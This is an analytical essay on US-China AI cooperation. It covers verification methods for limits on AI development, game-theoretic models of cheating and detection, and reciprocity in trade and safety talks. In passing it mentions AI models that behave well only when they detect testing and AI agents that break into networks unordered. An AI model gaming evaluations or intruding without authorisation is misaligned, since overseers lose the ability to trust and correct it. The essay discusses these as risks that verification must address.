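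The answer would also affect how Washington interprets the capability gap. If Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, they may find it hard to overtake those models, and better protection of the models might widen the gap again. If they don't, the same scores are evidence of a strong independent rival. The accusation came twelve days before the New York talks. It did not stop the two governments from starting a dialogue, but it gave each side another reason to doubt what the other would say there.

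### When proof exposes too much

Inspections could settle more of these questions than published scores or spying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals seldom agree to them. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits and spend the money on something else. But a state will accept limits only if monitoring can show that its rival is complying, and the same monitoring may reveal enough about the state's own forces to make it easier to attack. If any monitoring that could prove compliance would also endanger the state, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would keep it.

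Their cases are Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. His government feared that the inspectors would also learn how to find and attack him, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his security services.

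The testing agreement illustrates the trade-off. A still thinks B is 25 percent likely to be honest, but inspections now also harm A because B learns A's secrets from them.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost to A of exposure | Value to A of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations only | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Limited inspection | 50% | 0.1 | 1.025 |
| Full access | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

Staying out of the agreement is worth 1 to A, so A accepts only the limited inspection. If that inspection exposed 0.2 instead of 0.1, signing would be worth 0.925 and A would reject all three. An agreement would then be possible only if engineers found a method that catches as many cheats while exposing less.

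Exposure could be especially damaging in AI because the information that proves what a developer is doing is often information it needs to keep secret. An inspector who reads a company's training code can confirm what it is training, but may also learn methods that took years to develop. A copied set of weights would give a rival the entire model, whereas an inspector can count tanks or missiles without being able to carry one away. Even a list of data centres would help a military planner choose targets.

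### Methods for verifying limits on AI

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed methods that the United States and China might use to check each other's compliance. They assumed that both governments strongly wanted an agreement but might still use state resources to cheat. The table lists the main proposals and how ready Scher and Thiergart judged each to be in November 2024.

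| Method | What it could establish | What it would expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres, with chip counts and cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Exact sites and layout | Usable at once, if governments grant access |
| Location reports from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | General location | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | That the records of a chip's use are true | Code and data, unless the checking site is secure | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
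| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That a site cannot easily join a large training run | Hardware and cabling, but no code | Small changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | That a chip is doing the declared work | Very little, if they resist tampering | One version possible in under two years |
| Secure enclaves for testing models | That testers have the real model | Very little, if they resist attack | Basic versions soon, perhaps not safe against a state |
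| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Many kinds of cheating | Whatever the employee reveals | Strong precedent in other fields |

Checks on a limit on AI training would start with the chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and inspectors could follow them from the factory. A chip can report its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, and the delays show roughly how far it is from each one. The chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, so a government that extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

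Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, perhaps by accounting for every hour of their use and checking a sample of the records. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and inspectors can verify 95 percent of its 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a leading chip of 2023 managed in training, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours allow some 5 × 10²³ operations, or a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. One site would need more than a year and a half to cross the threshold unseen, but twenty sites could do it in a month through distributed training, which spreads one training run over many places. Small gaps in the records therefore become dangerous. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

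Limiting the connections between chips looks like the best compromise available in the near term. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions only have to send out text. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only slow links to the outside. They would have to examine hardware and cables but would never see code. The limits would have to change if developers learned to train with less communication. They would also do little to stop a developer from using such groups to generate practice answers for training another model. Generating these answers is now an important part of training.

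Secure processors would reduce exposure further. One design places a small processor beside the AI chip, in a casing that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor compares the chip's memory with the work its owner has declared, and could confirm that they match without revealing either. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design.

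An enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Testing a model inside an enclave could let a foreign tester examine it without seeing its weights, and the developer could not substitute a safer model. This would solve the access problem that keeps Chinese scientists from testing unreleased American models. It would not show whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

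Most of the methods that can ease the trade-off need years of development, and the one that is ready, visits to data centres, reveals a good deal to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. But they assume strong political will, which removes much of the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe. Two rivals that badly wanted an agreement might accept inspectors in their data centres, but Washington and Beijing have not yet publicly agreed on what an incident is. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now. His reasons, according to China Daily, are that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

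Roytburg reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with alerts. Rivals can accept this part most easily because each decides what to report, but for the same reason neither will learn from the channel how many incidents the other has not reported.

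## How repeated dealings sustain cooperation

A government that hides an AI incident from another government avoids embarrassment now, but if the other government finds out, it may stop sending warnings of its own. Honest reporting therefore depends partly on what each government expects from the other later. Oye (1985) noted in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states under anarchy cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that the prospect of meeting again can partly replace a guarantee, because a player who gains by cheating in a single prisoner's dilemma may not gain by it if the same two players will face each other many more times.

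### The condition for cooperation

Suppose A and B play the testing agreement once every three months, with no fixed end. Each keeps the agreement until it notices that the other has cheated, after which both skip the tests for good. Let δ be the weight A gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It combines A's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If A values a payoff three months away at 95 percent of the same payoff today, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the two states will still be dealing with each other then, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

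If A keeps the agreement, it gets 3 in every round. If it cheats and B takes *k* rounds to notice, A gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that. With later rounds weighted by δ, cheating is worth as much as a steady payoff of 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, or 5 − 4δᵏ. A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which means that δᵏ must be at least 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

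δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what A gains in each round of unnoticed cheating, here 2. The bottom is how far A's payoff falls once B retaliates, here 4.

If B notices cheating after one round, δ needs to be at least 0.5. If B takes four rounds, a full year, to notice, δ must be at least about 0.84, so A's 0.855 is just enough. If an election in B's country then lowers the chance of another round from 90 to 85 percent, A's δ falls to about 0.81 and cheating becomes A's better choice, although neither the technology nor A's patience has changed.

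Two states that meet this condition can sustain cooperation, but they may still fail to do so. If each expects the other to cheat in every round, each does best by cheating, however patient it is. Under permanent punishment, a single false alarm would also end the agreement. Governments would probably prefer a milder response such as tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, though errors can disrupt cooperation there too.

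Cooperation is even harder to sustain when states know when their dealings will end. If both states know that the tenth round is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Since both will cheat in the tenth round whatever happens, cooperating in the ninth brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, considers this problem of little practical importance because small changes to the game can prevent it, such as leaving the players unsure which round will be the last.

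### Ways to lengthen the shadow of the future

Meeting more often makes cooperation easier only if states also detect cheating sooner. Suppose A values a payoff a year away at 40 percent of the same payoff today. With yearly rounds and detection after one round, δ is 0.4 and cooperation fails. With quarterly rounds, δ rises to about 0.80, so cooperation holds if B notices cheating within the quarter. If B still needs a year to notice, *k* rises to 4, δᵏ is again 0.4, and cooperation fails.

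In Fearon's version of the condition, time runs continuously, and cooperation holds if the yearly discount rate multiplied by the detection lag in years is no more than the natural logarithm of (T − P)/(T − R). With the payoffs above, the limit is about 0.69. A government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year could therefore tolerate almost seven years of undetected cheating, and one that discounts it at 50 percent could tolerate about 17 months. The number of meetings is not in the formula, but meetings help if officials use them to compare records and so detect cheating sooner, or if they make the relationship more likely to continue.

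The US-China AI dialogue may benefit in the second way, because it is part of economic consultations that both governments hold for other reasons. A quarrel over AI is therefore less likely to end the dialogue than if it stood alone, as the Geneva talks of 2024 did. But a quarrel over trade could now interrupt the AI talks.

Dividing a large bargain into steps turns a single exchange into repeated dealings. Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they alternate small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money. Axelrod gives the example of the Sinai peninsula after the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American diplomat Henry Kissinger arranged for Israel to withdraw in stages matched to Egyptian steps towards normal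 relations.

If a single testing agreement is split into ten equal steps, a state that cheats on the first step gains 0.2 but then loses 0.2 on each of the remaining nine, or 1.8 in all before discounting. Cheating on the undivided agreement would gain it 2, with nothing further to lose. Only on the last step would a cheater have no later gains to lose, and the prospect of later business worth more than 0.2 to each side would deter cheating there. In AI, governments could compare tests of published models before they discuss unreleased ones. But some exchanges can't be divided into steps. Once a laboratory lets a rival copy a model's weights, it can't take them back if the rival breaks its side of the deal.

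Review dates address the problem of the last round, which arises when a treaty simply expires and its members know in advance when retaliation will stop mattering. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and they have continued to hold review conferences about every five years. A review lets members adjust terms that no longer suit them, which may keep a dissatisfied government from cheating. But it also gives that government a respectable moment to leave, so a review that members expect to fail shortens the shadow of the future.

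Detecting violations faster is usually the most effective way to sustain cooperation. Cutting the detection lag from four rounds to one lowers the required discount factor (δ), the weight a state gives to the next round's payoffs relative to this round's, from 0.84 to 0.5. Inspectors or chip records can shorten the lag without leaders having to become more patient.

### Fearon: a long future delays agreement

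In the calculations so far, a long future only helped cooperation, but they assumed that the states had already chosen an agreement. In Fearon's account, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. If they expect the agreement to last, its terms matter more, so each has a stronger reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

His model treats the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both sides go without the benefits of an agreement until one gives way. Suppose a testing agreement has two possible versions. One gives A 4 a year and B 2, the other gives A 2 and B 4, and each state gets 1 a year while they argue. A state that holds out gets 1 a year less than it would by conceding. If it wins, it gets an extra 2 a year for as long as the agreement lasts, which is worth 20 today to a state that discounts at 10 percent a year but only 4 to one that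 discounts at 50 percent.

In the equilibria with delay, neither side knows when the other will concede, and each concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. With these payoffs, the average wait is one divided by the discount rate.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection lag at which the losing side still complies | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
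| 10% | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2 years |

The middle column assumes that cheating still yields 5. The state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat, because it gains 3 by cheating and loses only 1 when the other side retaliates. Patient states can enforce even this lopsided deal when monitoring is poor, but they may spend a decade arguing over who gets the better terms.

These waits are not forecasts, because the same game has other equilibria in which one side concedes immediately. The model also allows only two possible deals, and it is unclear in bargaining theory whether patience causes delay when negotiators can compromise. Fearon had no good way to measure how much governments discount the future, so he offered cases rather than a full test.

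In two rounds of GATT trade talks, negotiators worried more about who would concede than about who would cheat. In the Kennedy Round, governments made their main concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. During the Uruguay Round, in the early 1990s, the United States and the European Community let repeated deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies.

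The early Cold War is harder to interpret. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a war of attrition, in which Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to give way first. But the Soviet Union was also refusing inspections, so an agreement might have been unenforceable anyway. Once satellites made it possible to count missiles from space, the two governments began serious talks and argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

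This order of events supports another of his predictions, that governments seldom bargain hard over an agreement they do not expect to be able to enforce. Until they do, they may discuss how to monitor one, or sign something vague for political reasons. The US-China dialogue looks like this earlier stage. The two governments have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI development, so neither is holding out for better terms. If verification improved enough to make a limit enforceable, the hard bargaining would probably start, and an American government that expected its lead to grow would have the same reason to wait that Dulles had.

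### When one advance could settle the contest

The threat of retaliation deters only if the victim will still be able to carry it out. Fearon notes that conditional retaliation can fail in civil wars because a faction that seizes the state can permanently weaken its opponents. Some people expect advanced AI to let one country do the same to its rivals.

The condition for cooperation needs one more term to allow for this. Suppose that by the time B notices A's cheating, there is a chance *v* that A's lead has become decisive. In that case A keeps getting 5 forever and B can do nothing about it. Otherwise B retaliates as before. A now keeps the agreement only if

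δᵏ(1 − *v*) ≥ 0.5

If *v* is 30 percent and B notices after one round, δ must be at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. If *v* is above 50 percent, even a state that values the distant future as much as today does better by cheating. Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain because it gives the cheater a longer period of easy gains and more time to build a decisive lead.

The size of *v* is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less likely to be able to dominate all the others than some people believe. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. A follower can learn from the leader's models or steal them, and with current security a leading laboratory cannot keep out a determined state. A government that fears defeat might sabotage or attack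 the leader's data centres. The faster a country races, the more likely it is to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would win.

These are good reasons to doubt that a short lead would be decisive, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that they are not conclusive. Better security could stop theft, and AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a large one. Their conclusion about incentives is more fragile, because it depends on racing alone being worth no more than mutual restraint. They model the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, then lower the 4 to 3 to reflect the doubts, so that racing is no longer always the better choice. They ask readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but if racing alone were worth 3.1, racing would always be the better choice again.

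Governments' beliefs about *v* also matter more than its true value. A government that wrongly expects the next model to settle the contest will cheat, and a rival that foresees this has little reason to sign an agreement.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on security devices for AI chips, estimate how likely a cheater must be to win for cheating to be worthwhile. They give mutual compliance a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only for a state that would win more than 74 percent of the time by moving first. They think quick detection could keep the odds closer to even. If victory is worth 2, however, the threshold drops to 56 percent. They also concede that a government would probably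 rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed, which in some cases makes cheating more attractive than in their calculation.

### Gan's model of an AI pause

In their model, the chance of winning by cheating is fixed, but in practice it may grow while an agreement is in force. Gan, an economist, studies this possibility in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which responds to a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier AI development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan asks how long two rivals would have reason to keep such a pause.

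The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower does its own research and absorbs the leader's ideas, and those ideas account for 81 percent of its progress at first. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to absorb, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that stopped.

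Both countries then agree to stop capability research for 36 months while they continue safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but each keeps installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks the pause later therefore starts from the same place with much more computing power. It would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. A standard that requires detection within a year would therefore be too slow by month 12, even if it was adequate at the start of the pause.

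In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race, while a country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. To deter cheating, the chance of detecting it in time must therefore be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. In the repeated game, the same fraction, (T − R)/(T − P), is the minimum weight a country must place on the future. With the testing agreement's payoffs, the minimum chance of detection would be 50 percent.

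As the window shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to keep the chance of timely detection at 32 percent, and that costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a pause rather than a race. The table converts Gan's monitoring requirements into costs on the same scale as the payoffs.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
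|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. Until then, both countries could voluntarily enter an agreement and keep it, though they could also race. After that, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

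The agreement can last longer, until month 25.5, if the countries also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, because this makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Gan's game therefore stops applying at that point, but the agreement does not fail. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

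The calibration is illustrative. There is no evidence to determine the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, and the speed of AI progress comes from a scenario, so month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. Gan shows that the result depends heavily on these inputs. The payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, while the scenario used for the rest of the model implies 80 percent. With the scenario's own risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. An agreement is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

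The model also assumes that a follower wins something important as soon as it passes the paused leader. This is reasonable if a temporary lead is enough, for example because a country can use it to disable its rival's computers. But in the calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first, so a follower has no decisive reason to cheat if only that level matters.

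A follower catches up sooner when its computing power is closer to the leader's. One that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. A pause may therefore become harder to keep if the United States and China become more evenly matched in chips, even though neither could then complain that the terms favoured the other.

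The minimum level of monitoring in this model is also a weak deterrent, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Governments that regard defeat as a threat to their survival would be unlikely to accept a two-in-three chance that a rival's cheating would succeed. The monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn.

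Other omissions make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they may be. Gan analyses a single review period without repeated renewals, so a country that cheats doesn't lose later agreements. Including those losses would make cheating less attractive, as in the repeated game. The countries could also tighten their detection standard as the pause went on, or plan an earlier restart.

Limiting new chips as well as research would be a more direct remedy. The response window shrinks in the model because computing power keeps growing, and without that growth a follower would need as long to catch up in the second year as in the first. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can follow research. But the same chips run AI services for ordinary customers, so a limit would make the pause more expensive for both countries and reduce the gain that has to cover the cost of monitoring.

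## Specific and diffuse reciprocity

In most of the previous section's calculations, a state that caught its partner cheating stopped cooperating for good. Governments more often answer a hostile act with limited retaliation, and a concession with a concession. Diplomats call this reciprocity, but Keohane (1986) argued in *Reciprocity in international relations* that the word covers two practices with different strengths.

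Under specific reciprocity, if Britain gave Japan a tool for testing models, it would expect something of similar value in return and would stop giving if it got nothing. Under diffuse reciprocity, Britain would give the tool to every member of a group, on the understanding that all of them would contribute something over the years, without calculating what each one owed. Britain's giving would still be conditional, because in Keohane's account this kind of cooperation depends on the group continuing to function, not on what any particular member does.

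Keohane adapted the distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity from the sociologist Peter Blau. In Blau's account, the parties to an economic exchange specify the benefits exactly and need no trust, while favours in a social exchange create vaguer obligations. Under specific reciprocity, governments have to agree on what each concession is worth and check that the other side delivered it. Diffuse reciprocity requires less measuring but a stronger sense of obligation. Keohane defined norms as standards that even egoists could follow, so this obligation doesn't imply self-sacrifice.

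Blau's point about trust holds best for simultaneous exchanges. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that a party that makes its concession first can lose out, so it has to trust its partner.

### Tit-for-tat and one misread act

Around 1980, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the testing agreement. The fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played each other in matches of 200 rounds. The shortest program, tit-for-tat, won. Submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which tit-for-tat also won, against 61 other entries written with the first result in mind.

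Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, because it never defects first. It won on total points because it got many different opponents to cooperate, while programs designed to exploit their opponents lowered each other's scores.

But tit-for-tat works badly when states make mistakes. Suppose A and B both use it, and in round 1 B wrongly concludes that A has skipped its tests.

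| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the agreement | Keeps it, but misreads A | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Keeps the agreement | Retaliates | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Retaliates | Keeps the agreement | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Keeps the agreement | Retaliates | 0 | 5 |

The pattern continues until another mistake, and each side averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or make both sides defect at the same time. In the long run, any error rate, however small, gives two tit-for-tat players the same average as two players who move at random, according to Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*. With these payoffs, that average is 2.25.

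Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that a more generous version of tit for tat does better when mistakes happen. It always returns cooperation but forgives one defection in three. If both players use it, a misread act leads to an average of two retaliations before cooperation resumes. When each player wrongly answers 1 percent of cooperative acts with defection, Grim's formula gives them an average payoff of about 2.97. At 10 percent, the average is still 2.72.

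The generous version also deters exploitation. An opponent that always defects gets 5 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. An opponent that cheats once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately, but two times in three it loses 3 to retaliation, so on average it breaks even. One third is therefore the highest rate of forgiveness at which an occasional cheat gains nothing. This assumes that later rounds count as much as the present one. If each round counts for 0.855 of the one before, as in the previous section's first example, the highest safe rate falls to about 22 percent. Governments that expect a short relationship must therefore forgive less often to deter cheating, although they need forgiveness just as much.

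### Why governments misread each other over AI

An attacker can route an intrusion through computers in several countries, so the victim may blame the wrong government. AI agents make blame even harder to assign, because a model may break into a system without anyone ordering it to.

The best response depends on who made the mistake. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) studied players who sometimes fail to carry out the move they have chosen. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against opponents that had not adapted to errors, but that a "contrite" version restored cooperation even faster against opponents that had. After defecting by accident, a contrite player accepts retaliation without hitting back. If a company's AI model broke into a foreign network, the company's government could likewise admit the intrusion and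 accept a limited sanction. Contrition does not help when the victim blames the wrong country, because the accused government has done nothing wrong and sees the sanction as an unprovoked attack. One of the two governments then has to be generous and leave a defection unpunished.

Private companies add to the confusion. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents computing power to Chinese companies, has diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls. Washington could see such a case as evasion that Beijing tolerated, while Beijing could see it as a private firm's business. In November 2026, President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions connected with the firm to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American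 AI* (2026). If so, Beijing probably didn't know about the concession and was therefore unlikely to reciprocate.

Even when both sides can see a concession, they may disagree about its value. Treasury Secretary Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese orders had come in, AsiaOne reported. American negotiators can count those licences as a favour, but Beijing has little reason to offer much in return for permission to buy chips that Chinese companies hardly order, especially while it wants those companies to use Chinese chips.

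A government may also be unwilling to respond in kind. Keohane's example was the Shiite hijacking of an American airliner in 1985. Many ethical doctrines would forbid the United States to respond by taking innocent Shiites hostage. Similarly, if a foreign AI agent disabled a hospital, a government that would not attack hospitals would have to choose some other response, which the other side might think excessive.

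### Tariffs, rare earths and chips

The United States and China have practised specific reciprocity most openly in trade. In April 2025 Trump announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China matched it on American goods. Washington then added 50 percentage points, and Beijing did the same. The two countries reached the rates in the table within ten days.

| Date | United States | China |
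|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs to 145% | Raises tariffs to 125% and restricts exports of rare earths |
| May 2025 | Cuts tariffs by 115 points | Cuts tariffs by 115 points |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Widens its controls on rare earths |
| 30 October 2025 | Agrees to suspend the subsidiary rule for a year and cut tariffs by 10 points | Agrees to suspend the wider controls for a year |
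| September 2026 | Pledges to work on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods | Pledges the same |

In April 2025, each government understood the other's tariff increases and wanted to match them. Rates stopped rising only when they had become too high for ordinary trade. Matching also made the tariffs easy to bring down, since each side could verify a cut of 115 percentage points on the day it happened.

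The autumn dispute is closer to the error in the model. The United States presented the subsidiary rule as closing a loophole in an existing policy, but China treated it as a breach of the truce and retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed another loophole, which let Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips rent them in data centres abroad. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, ABC News reported. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as an interim final rule. Trump left for Asia the same day,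 and his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen went ahead three days later.

Beijing may have chosen not to retaliate this time, as a generous player would. But there was also less of an agreement to breach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said at the New York talks in September that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. One week without retaliation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

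The easier exchanges have been slow too. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in principle on a Board of Trade to arrange tariff cuts on goods that neither government considers strategic, such as farm products and holiday decorations. The Straits Times put the target at $30 billion in each direction, an unusually exact equivalence for diplomacy. The board started work in September, but the Shenzhen summit produced no deal, and the final decision was delayed until the leaders' December meeting in Miami. Rare earths are harder to settle, because a government can lift a ban and still issue licences slowly. In September the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

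### Was any AI safety step part of the bargain?

Neither government has announced taking an AI safety step in return for a tariff cut, a rare-earth licence or a chip, or trading one safety measure for another. The same officials discussed AI and trade at the same meetings in New York, so they could have linked the two privately, but the public record shows only that the safety talks ran alongside the trade bargain.

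The safety commitments are reciprocal in a weaker sense, because each government promised the same thing. Both will use the incident channel, and both accept that humans should be involved in military decisions. Peeler (2018), in *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order*, distinguishes reciprocal commitments in treaties from reciprocity as a policy device, which a state can use regardless of the law. The AI commitments resemble the first kind, though they are not in a treaty. For the second kind, one government would have to make its safety measures depend on the other's, and neither has said it does. Bessent has said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions.

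One advantage of keeping the subjects apart is that China would have less reason to stop reporting AI incidents because of a dispute over soybeans. But the chip controls are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, Stanciuc writes, and by excluding them Washington also excluded what it could most easily have traded for Chinese safety commitments. The two governments could still exchange like for like. For example, each could test one of the other's published models and hand over the complete records. Since both would be giving the same thing, they would not have to agree on what each concession was worth.

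### Sharing without matched returns in the International Network

The International Network is closer to diffuse reciprocity. Its members share methods with all the others and have no agreed list of what each must supply.

Suppose that writing up a test takes a member one unit of effort, and that the test is worth 0.3 units to each of the other nine members. If two members traded one test for another, each would put in 1 and get back 0.3, so no pair would bother. If all ten contribute to the group, each receives 2.7 and comes out 1.7 ahead. But a member that contributes nothing still receives 2.7 and avoids the effort. The arrangement can survive five such members, because the five contributors would each still receive 1.2 from the others. With only four contributors, each would receive 0.9, which is less than the effort it put in, so it would do better to stop.

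Singapore and Britain have been the most visible contributors, because between them they led the second and third joint exercises. Participants in the third also used American code, although the United States took no part. Specific reciprocity would rule out this kind of unmatched contribution. Most other members supplied translators and graders. These contributions are smaller but hard to replace, since even a well-funded institute may lack staff who can judge an answer in Telugu or Kiswahili. Members with little capacity to design tests probably receive more than they give. However, leading an exercise is only a rough measure of contribution, because it leaves out staff time and money.

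The Network publishes its guidance, so outsiders benefit as well, including Chinese laboratories, which contributed nothing to it. This does the members little harm, because they can still use a method after others adopt it, and they may even want foreign developers to test their own models properly. The greater danger is that the few institutes doing most of the work will lose interest or funding.

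Obligation may have little to do with this work. Singapore's institute needs multilingual tests for its own region, and Britain's would study hacking anyway. If both would have done the same work without expecting anything in return, the Network is closer to what Keohane called harmony than to cooperation. A member that took on burdensome work mainly because it was its turn would be better evidence of diffuse reciprocity.

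### Can matched exchange grow into general obligation?

Matched exchange suits the United States and China because it requires little trust. Either can stop as soon as the other does, so neither has to believe in the other's good intentions. But it risks spirals of retaliation like that of April 2025, and the two countries can exchange only what they can value and check. A general obligation lets a group share things whose value nobody can measure, but a distrustful government would expect its rivals to take the benefits and give nothing back. If Washington shared its best AI tests with Beijing on the understanding that Beijing would someday share something useful in return, it could not tell whether a delay meant that Beijing was slow or dishonest.

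Computer models suggest that strict reciprocity can create the conditions for looser forms of reciprocity. Grim repeated Nowak and Sigmund's simulation with 121 strategies, all prone to error, in which successful strategies multiplied. Defectors did best at first. Tit-for-tat had all but eliminated them by the 250th generation, and then lost ground to versions that forgave 10, 20 and finally 30 percent of defections. Generous strategies could not have won at the start because too many defectors would have exploited them. When Grim let players deal only with their neighbours, even more generous strategies did well, and the best appeared to be one that forgave two defections in three. A constant cheat would average 3.67 against such a player, more than it could get by cooperating. The generous strategy can still spread, because generous neighbours do well together and others copy them. It is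 plausible that exploitation also has to become unprofitable before generosity is safe among governments, although they do not multiply when they score well, as the programs do.

*Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) identifies two patterns between specific and diffuse reciprocity, in which partners care about both the value and the timing of concessions but accept an imbalance in one of them. It traces how the patterns shifted in relations between Washington and Moscow from 1947 to 1997. In AI, two governments might insist that incident reports be equally detailed but accept that one of them sends five before the other sends any.

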